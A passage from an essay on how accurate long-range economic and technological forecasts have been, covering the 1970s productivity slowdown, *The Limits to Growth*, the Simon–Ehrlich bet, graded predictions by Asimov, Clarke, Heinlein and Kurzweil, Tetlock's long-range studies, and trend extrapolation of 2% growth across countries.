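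The slowdown was also hard to detect at first. Annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 percentage points, so the average over n years has a standard error of about 1.7 ÷ √n. A drop of 1.3 points is twice that error only after about seven years. In 1975 an economist could still reasonably blame the slowdown on the oil shock and the recession.

Computers spread through American offices in those years much as the Triple Revolution committee had expected. In 1987 Solow, who had served on President Johnson's automation commission, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

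### The Limits to Growth and Paul Ehrlich

The most famous pessimists of the period also extrapolated from past trends. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Dennis Meadows, wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople and scientists. The team built a computer model, World3, that linked population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, and ran it under different assumptions to see whether growth would level off or end in collapse.

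In the "standard run" of *The Limits to Growth*, which assumes no major change in policy or behaviour, industrial output and food per person rise into the early twenty-first century, then fall steeply as resources become costly to extract. Population peaks some decades later. If the initial stock of resources is doubled, growth lasts longer, but pollution ends it. In other runs, society limits births and investment early enough for living standards to level off without a crash. *The Limits to Growth* presented these runs as patterns of behaviour, not exact predictions. Its general conclusion was that if present trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years.

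Critics often say the book predicted that the world would run out of copper, oil and other materials before 2000. This comes from a table of how long known reserves would last. If reserves equal s years of current use, and use grows at a rate g per year, they last

ln(1 + g × s) ÷ g

years. Known copper reserves equalled 36 years of use, and use was growing by 4.6% a year, which gives 21 years. With five times as much copper, the answer is 48 years instead of 180. The team gave both figures and expected miners to find more, so the table was not a forecast that copper would be gone by 1993. The formula does show how steady growth in use eats up even a very large discovery.

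However, known reserves are a poor guide to how much exists, since companies have little reason to look for copper that they won't sell for fifty years. Since 1972, miners have dug up more than twice the copper reserves known that year, and known reserves are now about three times as large. EUISS also criticises the model for using world totals and averages, and for leaving out changes in human behaviour. The model did not include prices, which rise when something is scarce and lead people to use less of it or look for a substitute.

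In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared thirty years of data with the model in *The Limits to Growth* and found a good match to its standard run. But the standard run shows growth throughout those thirty years, as almost any optimist's forecast would. The match is therefore weak evidence for the collapse that the run shows later, and the book's main warning is still largely untested.

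Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, made a more definite prediction. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, far fewer than in the decade before. New varieties, with more fertiliser and irrigation, roughly doubled India's wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972.

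EUISS also says Ehrlich predicted that American life expectancy would drop to 42 by 1980. It was almost 74 that year. The figure of 42 came from his imagined history of the 1970s, so it is fairer to count it as a bad scenario than as a forecast. His famine prediction, however, was a forecast, and it failed.

### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would make resources more plentiful, offered to bet that the price of any raw material would fall. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000, adjusted for inflation, on 29 September 1990, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

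The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and the real price of all five metals fell. The basket was worth $423.93 in 1980 dollars, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon had taken the riskier side, since he could win at most $1,000 but could lose any amount.

Simon was also lucky with his dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the inflation of the 1970s, and an international agreement to prop up the price of tin broke down in 1985. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski repeated the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won a little over 60% of them. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy later measured prices in hours of work, as Nordhaus had done for light, and found that Simon would have won about 70%.

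These results are compatible. If a metal's real price stays level while real wages grow by 1.5% a year, buying it takes 14% less work after ten years. Simon then wins easily when we count hours of work, but his actual bet, on real prices, is close to a coin toss. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the ten-year periods overlap. A century contains only ten separate decades, and a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses about 38% of the time.

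So Simon's win is only modest evidence for his theory. Suppose he had a 70% chance of winning the bet if his theory was right and a 40% chance if Ehrlich's was. His win then multiplies the odds in favour of his theory by 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75, and someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give Simon's a probability of about 64%. The fact that the predicted famines did not happen is much stronger evidence against Ehrlich.

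Metal prices are also a poor measure of the state of the climate or wildlife. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet, on fifteen trends including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare such as life expectancy.

### The long boom

By the late 1990s American productivity was growing quickly again, and many people credited computers and the internet. In July 1997 *Wired* published "The Long Boom" by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, who described 25 years of prosperity to come. They wrote that growth could eventually double the world economy every dozen years, which takes about 6% a year. Over the next two decades the world economy grew roughly 3% to 4% a year, depending on how statisticians compare currencies. At that rate it doubles in about 18 to 24 years.

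Schwartz and Leyden were right that the gains would reach far beyond rich countries. The share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from about three in ten to about one in ten by 2019. Schwartz and Leyden also listed ten things that could spoil the boom, including terrorism, a plague and new technology that failed to raise productivity.

Growth in output per hour did accelerate in the United States, to about 2.9% a year from 1995 to 2004, nearly double the earlier rate. The faster growth continued after the crash in technology shares that began in 2000, but growth then slowed to about 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2019. The slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008, and smartphones did not reverse it. The nine years of faster growth left output per hour about 13% higher than it would have been at the slower rate, which is less than the one-time gain of 19% in Jones's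 calculation for AI. "The Long Boom" appeared two years into the acceleration, which lasted about seven more years.

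## How accurate past forecasters were, and which ones are remembered

People still quote Macaulay on 1930 and Keynes on 2030 partly because so much of what they predicted came true. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that to find out whether anyone can predict the future, we should ask how good past thinkers were in general, rather than choose the ones who are "famous because they got some big things right". Holden Karnofsky quotes this challenge and tries to meet it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and wanted to know how seriously to take long-range forecasts about AI.

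### How memory changes the score

Suppose 20 out of 100 forecasts come true, and people remember half of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. They would then remember 10 right forecasts and 4 wrong ones. Since 71% of the remembered forecasts came true, a reader who knows only those would think the forecasters were more than three times as accurate as they were.

Collections of comically wrong forecasts reverse this selection effect. Turchin's *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* describes *The Future That Never Was*, a project in which Popular Mechanics and the novelist Gregory Benford went through predictions the magazine had printed between 1902 and 1969. If an editor keeps half of the wrong forecasts and 5% of the right ones, the same 100 forecasts yield 40 failures and one success, and the share that came true falls to about 2%.

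In general, the odds that a remembered forecast was right are

p ÷ (1 − p) × r ÷ w,

where p is the share of all forecasts that come true, r is the chance that people remember a right one and w is the chance that they remember a wrong one. Nobody knows r ÷ w for old predictions of plenty. If 71% of the remembered ones were right, the true share could be 71% (if people remember both kinds equally well), 20% (if they remember successes ten times as well) or 11% (if they remember them twenty times as well). Collecting more famous examples doesn't help, because they have all been through the same filter.

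Fame can mislead us about forecasters as well as forecasts. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, 2010) found that, among economists in a regular Wall Street Journal survey, those who had correctly called extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. Someone who keeps forecasting a boom or a crash will come closest when one arrives but will be far off in ordinary years.

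The way round this is to fix a list of forecasts without regard to how they turned out, and then grade every one.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred inventions

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* contains income projections and a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel grade all 100 for his paper *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002).

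The eight panellists came from industry and universities and worked independently. They graded each innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), with 3 for something that might still happen. An innovation counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better. About 45% met that standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), a review of the exercise by Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the history of forecasting for Open Philanthropy. Forecasts about business computers, lasers, cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts to the home got the best grades. Forecasts of months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

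Forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes this to steady trends in computing that were already under way in 1967. Equipment was becoming more capable and cheaper, and falling costs let more people experiment with it, which helped keep the trend going. Forecasters could extrapolate from these trends successfully, but they had no comparable trend for hibernation.

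The 45% looks worse given how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They said they accepted all but 5–10% of the estimates on the list, though that may not mean they expected 90 or more to come true. Muehlhauser found further evidence in the 25 "less likely" innovations that the book lists after the hundred. The book gives these rough betting odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. If Kahn and Wiener considered each of the hundred more likely than any of these, they must have given each a better than 83% chance, and should have expected at least 83 to come true.

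This is poor calibration, meaning that forecasters' confidence poorly matches how often their forecasts come true. Muehlhauser points out that people with no training are better calibrated on general-knowledge questions, where they are right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

Still, nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items, so we can't tell how many an ordinary engineer would have got right. Several forecasts were worded so loosely that the panellists disagreed about whether they had come true. One predicted new techniques for keeping physically fit, which was almost certain to happen. The scale also measured more than accuracy, since the top grade was for forecasts that were "truly remarkable" as well as correct.

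### Three science-fiction writers

For his own test, Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about technology but had not become famous by predicting it correctly. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade their predictions. Its report is Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*.

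Arb excluded the three men's fiction and searched 475 files of their essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, for predictions about technology and its effects. Contractors helped score the results, and Arb offered readers $5 for each entry they could show to be wrong. The table covers forecasts made at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" forecasts are those that the graders thought went beyond the trends of the time or had no trend behind them.

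| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out unclear cases | Right, counting unclear cases as wrong | Difficult forecasts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have reached Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel.

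Asimov was right in 44% of his 52 forecasts with clear results and Heinlein in 32% of his 60, a gap that could easily be luck. The gap on difficult forecasts is much harder to explain by luck, since Asimov got nearly half of them right and Heinlein got one.

Arb's graders had to make many decisions with little evidence. Most of the forecasts had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts. The graders also had to judge, several decades later, how difficult each forecast had been, and by then the ones that came true looked obvious. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project, recalls that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name.

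Context could also change a grade. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that we would have space travel in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because he was describing a world in which ordinary people retire to the Moon. Without that context, a reader could call it a good forecast, since Sputnik flew eight years later and astronauts followed.

Choosing forecasters for their fiction reduces the selection effect but may not remove it. A novelist whose imagined future soon looked silly would probably have lost readers, and might never have been counted among the Big Three.

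### Kurzweil's record

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has probably had his predictions graded more than any other living futurist. He has argued for decades that technology improves exponentially and that the improvement itself speeds up. In 1999 he published long lists of forecasts for 2009 and 2019.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 of 108 forecasts "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. On a longer list from several books, he gave himself 127 out of 147, or 86%.

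In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people took part, each taking the statements in a different random order. A second group, recruited through another website, judged them more harshly. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers.

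The lowest score comes from a 2022 review by the software engineer Dan Luu. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written, with no credit for being roughly right.

| Who graded Kurzweil | What they graded | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 forecasts for 2009 | 94% | 6% |
| Armstrong's first group | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
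| Armstrong's second group | The same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's group in 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 forecasts for various years | 7% | 93% |

Kurzweil did worse over twenty years than over ten. More than half of the marks for his 2019 predictions were a flat "false", and the volunteers who graded his predictions about virtual reality unanimously rejected several, such as a convincing artificial sense of touch. The prediction with the best average mark, one of his few about who would share in the gains, was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

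Luu disputes the 2020 totals, which pool the marks of all the volunteers, 12% of which were "true". When Luu averaged the marks for each statement instead, only 3 of the 105 statements (about 3%) came out as "true". But averaging pulls results towards the middle of the scale, because a few dissenting marks can keep a statement from coming out as "true" or "false". Only 32 statements (30%) came out as "false" by the same method. Luu also objects that volunteers could skip statements. This is a serious problem for the smaller 2009 exercise but matters less for 2019, when 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement.

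About a quarter of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were more or less right, and two-thirds were more or less wrong. No outside grader's figures were close to his own.

### Why Karnofsky says "fine" and Luu says "poor"

The other futurists whom Luu could score did about as badly as Kurzweil. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first part of a 1997 book, which was all Luu read of it, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Others had made forecasts too vague or too distant to grade. Karnofsky looked at forecasts by Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein, Kurzweil, and Kahn and Wiener, and concluded that you could call such forecasters "mediocre" but not "hopeless".

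The two reviews mostly cover different people. Luu's forecasters came from a list of people known for predicting the future, and bold claims are a good way to get onto such a list, for the reason Denrell and Fang identified. Karnofsky's science-fiction writers were known for their fiction, so they had less need to astonish anyone with their nonfiction. Neither group represents forecasters in general.

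Grading rules also explain much of the difference between accuracy scores, because graders who agree on every fact can still give scores that differ by a factor of three. Suppose a forecaster's predictions each have three parts, and each part has an independent 60% chance of being right. A grader who marks every part separately will give an average score of 60%. The score will be 65% if the grader counts a prediction as correct when at least two parts are right, and 22% if all three must be right.

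Scores for real forecasts depend on the grader's rules. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a set of predictions from 2004, but says that a grader who rewarded the right general direction would give him 7 or 8. Luu would also change Arb's scores by counting near misses as wrong and excluding some successes because they predicted nothing. In one passage that Arb marked as right, for example, Asimov only asked whether computers would make sport less interesting.

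A strict rule for scoring forecasts is fairer if someone plans to act on the exact words, but it can also give perverse results. If a forecast made in 1999 says a machine will exist by 2009 and the machine goes on sale in 2010, the forecast counts as a failure, even though anyone who believed it in 1999 would have been better informed than most people.

A forecaster's accuracy also depends on how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan reported that he had won all 23 of his settled public bets. He did this mainly by betting against people who had made rash claims, which shows good judgement about other people's forecasts but would never have produced an early prediction of the smartphone. Karnofsky is impressed by Asimov's 44% because many of the forecasts were detailed and far from obvious. Luu gives Kurzweil little credit for his few successes because they were dull predictions,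 such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, while his bold ones failed.

In one of those bold forecasts, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. Luu found that the annual gain was actually about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poor countries catching up. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over the next decade. Luu thinks most of the futurists, like Kurzweil, took one powerful idea, usually exponential growth, and rounded the evidence up to fit it. Luu also looked briefly at well-known pessimists, including Ehrlich, and they seemed no more accurate.

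Karnofsky and Luu also have different purposes. Karnofsky argues that if forecasts about AI have even Asimov's chance of being right, we should take them seriously because so much would follow. That is reasonable, since a one-in-three chance of enormous change is worth preparing for. But it would be a bad reason to stop saving for retirement, and a confident statement that AI will make everyone rich by a certain date invites people to rely on it. Luu's word is better for judging such statements, because nobody in either review who made many bold, long-range forecasts got clearly more than half of them right.

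Karnofsky expects today's forecasters to do better than the science-fiction writers he examined because they spend far more time on the evidence and state their uncertainty as probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is only as good as the knowledge behind it. The conclusion of one long AI report that Karnofsky relied on depends heavily on how fast computing will become cheaper, and Luu says the report's estimate of this was close to a guess. The studies of old forecasts can't settle this argument because hardly any of the old forecasters stated probabilities.

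### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead.

Vagueness is the most common problem in grading old forecasts. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but it could do nothing else, and there is no way to decide whether it counts. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easier to grade. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high. Even exact forecasts can be hard to check. When researchers tried to grade one about the number of Americans aged 14 and over, they found two sources that disagreed substantially.

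Most past forecasters also didn't say how sure they were. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they were 50% confident and badly if they were 90% confident, and a word like "likely" could mean either. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, since even the most prominent forecasting projects rarely planned to check the results.

The most damaging flaw in the studies above is that they have no baseline. To know whether 45% is good, we need to know how a simple method, such as polling educated people or drawing a straight line through past data, would have done on the same questions. Karnofsky mentions two other studies, which found accuracy of 76% and 37%. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether the forecasters who scored 76% were twice as skilled or had easier questions.

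Even if one method beats another, the reason usually remains unclear, because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random. Muehlhauser adds that past forecasters' training and questions may have been too different from a modern foundation's for a useful comparison.

After tracking down many old predictions, Muehlhauser wrote in an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists had been much better than educated opinion at judging what would become technically possible. He thought they were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to predict which inventions would sell or how these would change society. He said these were only his impressions, but they fit Macaulay and Birkenhead quite well.

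### Forecasts with probabilities attached

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking the questions himself. From the 1980s he had experts put probabilities on political and economic events, and waited to see what happened. His best-known results covered forecasts up to about five years ahead, and accuracy declined towards chance over that range. He later wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or the economy ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious" and occasional lucky hits.

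A few of Tetlock's questions covered much longer periods, and by 2022 he could grade the forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions asked which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, and the other asked which countries' borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these events because they happen slowly and seldom, to give forecasters "a sporting chance".

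The score measures how well forecasters distinguished countries that went nuclear from countries that didn't. If one country of each kind is picked at random, the score is the probability that the forecaster had given the higher chance to the one that went nuclear. Pure guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), reports that specialists forecasting nuclear proliferation scored 0.98 for accuracy at five years and 0.97 at twenty-five, while people with expertise in other areas fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Border changes were harder for everyone to predict. Accuracy fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at twenty-five, and specialists did no better than the rest.

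A forecaster can rank countries perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving the likely ones 99% and all the others 90%. To check calibration, we can add up the specialists' average 25-year probabilities for all 23 countries. They expected about 3.8 countries to declare nuclear weapons, and three did (India, Pakistan and North Korea). That is far closer than Kahn and Wiener came, but with only three declarations, one more or one fewer would change how accurate the forecasts look. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance, the highest for any country that did not declare nuclear weapons.

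Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, the measure of expertise was crude, the probability scale had flaws and the forecasters had to hurry. Some of the questions were also easy, since no one needs special knowledge to think Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to become a nuclear power.

Even so, this is good evidence against the view that accuracy must vanish after ten years. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested in a commentary that how regular the underlying process is matters more than how far ahead the forecast looks. A specialist can check whether a country has the materials, skills and motives it needs to build a bomb, but borders change for too many different reasons to be checked in this way. He also gave an example from his own research where the distant future was easier to predict than the near future. Economic development makes democracy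 more likely, but the effect is clearer over the long run.

### Newer methods

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which is one reason so few people have done anything like it. In January 2025 Jonny Spicer of Sage, a group that builds forecasting tools, announced that he was trying to automate the work with language models. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a trial on a single newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found 10 of these and gave 7 of them the same score as Arb had.

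This is encouraging, but the test was very small. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that either was right. He had first tried an older model, which found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run. He didn't ask the model to judge how difficult each forecast had been, which he expected to be trickier.

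Judging how difficult a forecast was to make may be the hardest part of grading to automate. A grader has to know what happened to mark the forecast right or wrong, but should ignore that knowledge when judging its difficulty. People can't do that reliably, and language models have read about the outcomes too. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) ran into this problem when it placed teams of AI agents in successive periods of the past fifty years and had them run companies. The agents' scores rose as they relied more on hindsight, so the scores can't show whether the agents had learned anything.

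*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests statistical models instead of human forecasters. The models estimate how likely the best performance in a given technology is to advance in a given year. Each model is scored on all 2,393 of its predictions for 2005 to 2023, so nobody can select the successes. A simple model used four facts about the technology's past record. Adding twenty indicators about the products on sale made the predictions less accurate in most years, and advances that were given higher probabilities happened less often than predicted.

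These tests all used fairly precise questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that a forecaster can be well calibrated on precise short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a certain test score by next year, but poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones. Whether people will live in abundance is a very vague question unless someone defines abundance with a number.

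### From inventions to incomes

Almost all of this evidence is about inventions. Albright's panel graded a list of technologies, and Arb dropped any prediction unrelated to technology. The lamplighter comparison concerns forecasts of living standards, and people who predicted inventions well did not necessarily predict living standards well.

In a small example from his 1998 book, Dixon was right about the technology of telephone lines and roughly how cheap they would become, but wrong about what people would do with them. He concluded that homes would have a great many lines by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead.

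*The Year 2000* shows the same gap on a larger scale. Kahn and Wiener were about 80% right about computers and communications, the technologies that people now associate most with the period, but they expected Americans to be about a third richer in 2000 than they turned out to be. The economist John Kay, looking back at the book, notes that a writer in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. He suggests that this exceptional sector may have misled us about how fast everything else is changing, and that the modest growth figures may be accurate.

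The income projections in that book can also be compared with a simple baseline, which the technology studies lack. A forecaster in 1965 who assumed that every country would grow at the long-run American rate of 2% a year would have predicted that income per person would double everywhere by 2000. That forecast would have been closer than Kahn and Wiener's for the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, and worse only for China. Four countries are too few to prove much, and the 2% rule is easier to choose in hindsight. But in Tetlock's early results, experts also had trouble beating simple extrapolation when they forecast economic indicators.

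Kurzweil also made a few forecasts about prosperity. The New Atlantis quotes one from a list that the journalist Alex Knapp graded. Kurzweil expected progress in computing to bring continued economic expansion through 2009, and falling prices well outside the computer industry. In 2009 American output fell by more than 2%, in the worst recession since the 1930s. Consumer prices fell slightly that year, but mainly because the price of oil had collapsed. In the ten years from 1999, computers improved enormously, but American income per person rose by only about a tenth.

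Luu, on the other hand, credits Kurzweil with correctly predicting that no economic collapse would end growth. Both judgements are fair, because the economy had recovered by 2019. Kurzweil was wrong about the year but right that growth would resume, though anyone extrapolating the old trend would have predicted that too.

Nobody seems to have assessed forecasts of income the way Albright and Arb assessed forecasts of inventions, with a complete list, fixed rules and a simple baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus has begun to collect the material such a study would need. In *Forecasting Our World in Data*, 20 professional forecasters and members of the public gave numerical forecasts for measures of technology, development and social progress over the next hundred years. The last of those forecasts can be checked at about the same time as Altman's.

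## Extending steady growth a century ahead

A forecast of flat 2% annual growth would have been more accurate than most of Kahn and Wiener's income projections, and 2% is also the long-run American growth rate. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2024) still draws a straight line at that rate through the American data. The obvious forecast is to extend the line for another century.

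### A forecast from 1929

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested this kind of forecast. He imagined an economist in 1929 who somehow has good figures for American income per person back to 1880 and wants to predict income in 1987. The economist fits the line

ln y = a + b × t,

where y is income per person, t is the number of years since 1880, and b is the growth rate. Taking the logarithm of income turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, which the economist can then extend.

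Income grew by an average of 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929. If we set income in 1929 at 100, another 58 years at that rate takes it to 283. Actual growth averaged 1.75%, which takes it to 274. Jones reports a slightly larger error of about 5%, because he extends the fitted trend line, which doesn't pass exactly through the 1929 figure. An economist making his forecast in 1929 would therefore have come within about 5% without knowing about the Depression, the Second World War, antibiotics or computers. The forecast was a little too high, so nothing invented in those decades had pushed income above the old trend.

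The match is much looser in newer statistics. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones puts growth at 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. If income in 1929 is again set to 100, growth at the earlier rate would have raised it to 390 by 2007, but it reached about 559, or 43% more. The extra twenty years explain little of the difference, because current official figures show that income had already risen about 3.9-fold by 1987, compared with 2.7-fold in the data Jones used in 1995. Growth has been slower since 2007, and by 2022 income was about 30% above the forecast from 1929.

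An error of 43% after 78 years is still a good result for such a simple method, since the annual growth rate was off by less than half a percentage point. But the famous 5% depended partly on the statistics available in 1995.

The forecast also depends on when the economist makes it. American income per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Someone who compared 1880 with 1933 would have found growth of about 1% a year and, extending that rate, would have predicted less than half of Americans' actual income in 1987. Jones avoids this problem in his later figures by measuring from one business-cycle peak to another, but a forecaster in the middle of a slump can't know when the next peak will come.

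Even a century of data leaves the underlying growth rate uncertain. Jones found that average growth in 1950–1987 was less than 0.1 percentage points higher than in 1880–1929. But growth varies so much from year to year that the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.9. The record shows no sign of a lasting change in the rate, but a fairly large one could have gone undetected.

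### Countries that were rich once

The United States is an easy example of steady growth to pick in hindsight. The economist Bradford De Long explained the problem with such choices in a reply to William Baumol, who had studied sixteen countries and found that those with the lowest productivity in 1870 had grown fastest since. Baumol's data covered only countries that had become rich by the late twentieth century. This left out countries that were poor in 1870 and stayed poor, so any country in the sample that started poor had to have grown quickly. The pattern therefore didn't show that poorer countries naturally catch up.

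De Long (1988), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, chose countries by how rich they had been in 1870. He dropped Japan, which had been too poor, and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. In this sample, the tendency of poorer countries to catch up with richer ones was much weaker, and he showed that errors in the 1870 figures could account for the rest of it.

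The same bias affects the 2% line. Suppose a forecaster in 1929 had extended the trend of another promising country. The table shows the results, using rough figures from Maddison's series and, for recent years, official statistics. It uses average growth between the first and last years of each base period instead of a fitted line.

| Country and base period | Growth a year | Forecast for | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Forecast error |
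|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1880–1929 (Jones's 1995 data) | 1.8% | 1987 | 2.8-fold | 2.7-fold | 3% too high |
| Argentina, 1870–1929 | 2.1% | 1987 | 3.3-fold | 1.6-fold | About 100% too high |
| Japan, 1900–1929 | 1.9% | 1987 | 2.9-fold | 8-fold | More than 60% too low |
| Japan, 1973–1990 | 3.0% | 2019 | 2.4-fold | 1.3-fold | About 80% too high |
| Britain, 1950–2007 | 2.2% | 2024 | 1.45-fold | 1.07-fold | About 35% too high |

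Argentina in 1929 was about as rich as France or Germany, and its income had been growing slightly faster than America's. A forecaster with only those figures could not have foreseen the coups, trade barriers and inflation that followed. The second Japanese forecast already allows for the slowdown of the 1970s. A trend fitted to all forty years from 1950 to 1990 would have predicted a fivefold rise by 2019. Part of Japan's shortfall comes from ageing, since retired people count in the population but produce little of the measured output. Britain had the longest steady record of the three, but its forecast went wrong almost as soon as the base period ended.

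These examples are biased too, because Argentina, Japan after 1990 and Britain after 2008 are well known as disappointments. Jones's 1995 paper gives a more balanced sample of fourteen other rich countries. In six of them, including Japan, Germany and Britain, growth was detectably faster after 1950 than before 1929, so extending the old trend would have been too pessimistic. In several of the fourteen, growth then slowed as recovery from the war ended, so extending the postwar trend would have been too optimistic. Hardly any country grew as steadily as the United States.

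This weakens the level claim less than it seems to. A forecast of how rich the leading countries will be in 2124 doesn't depend much on which countries they are, though that matters a great deal to people in the countries that fall behind. Some country may well keep growing at 2% even if others don't.

### How long fast growth lasts

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) asked whether China and India would keep growing as fast as most forecasters assumed. Using a much larger sample of up to 142 countries, they measured how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.36, depending on the decades. Past growth therefore explained only about 6% to 13% of the differences in countries' growth in the following decade, and almost none across a gap of two decades.

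This is regression to the mean. A country with unusually fast growth has usually had some temporary help, such as good luck or a backlog of foreign technology to copy, and its growth tends to move back towards the average when the help runs out. The simplest equation that Pritchett and Summers estimated, for growth in 2000–2010, was

growth in the next decade = 2.3% + 0.205 × growth in this decade.

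A country growing at 9% a year would be expected to slow to about 4.1% in the next decade and 3.1% in the one after, so its income would double over the twenty years. If growth stayed at 9%, income would reach 5.6 times its starting level.

According to official figures, Chinese income per person grew by about 5.6% a year between 2013 and 2023. That was far below the earlier pace and somewhat below the 6.6% that the OECD forecast for 2011–2030, but well above the 4.1% implied by the equation. India also grew faster than the equation implied. So both countries slowed towards the average, but by less than a typical country would have.

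Pritchett and Summers blame several famous forecasting mistakes on treating a country's recent growth as a permanent trait. Paul Samuelson wrote in his economics textbook in 1961 that the Soviet Union had a substantial chance of overtaking the United States by the 1980s. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to keep outgrowing everyone else. The same mistake made forecasters too pessimistic about Africa, where many economies began growing faster soon afterwards.

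None of this is a reason to expect a slowdown in America, whose 2% growth is already about average for the world. It does suggest that if AI brought one country five or ten years of exceptional growth, we could infer little from them about the following decade. But Pritchett and Summers studied differences between countries, and most fast growers were catching up with a frontier that moved slowly. We can't use their results to predict what would happen if the frontier itself moved faster.

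### More researchers for the same growth

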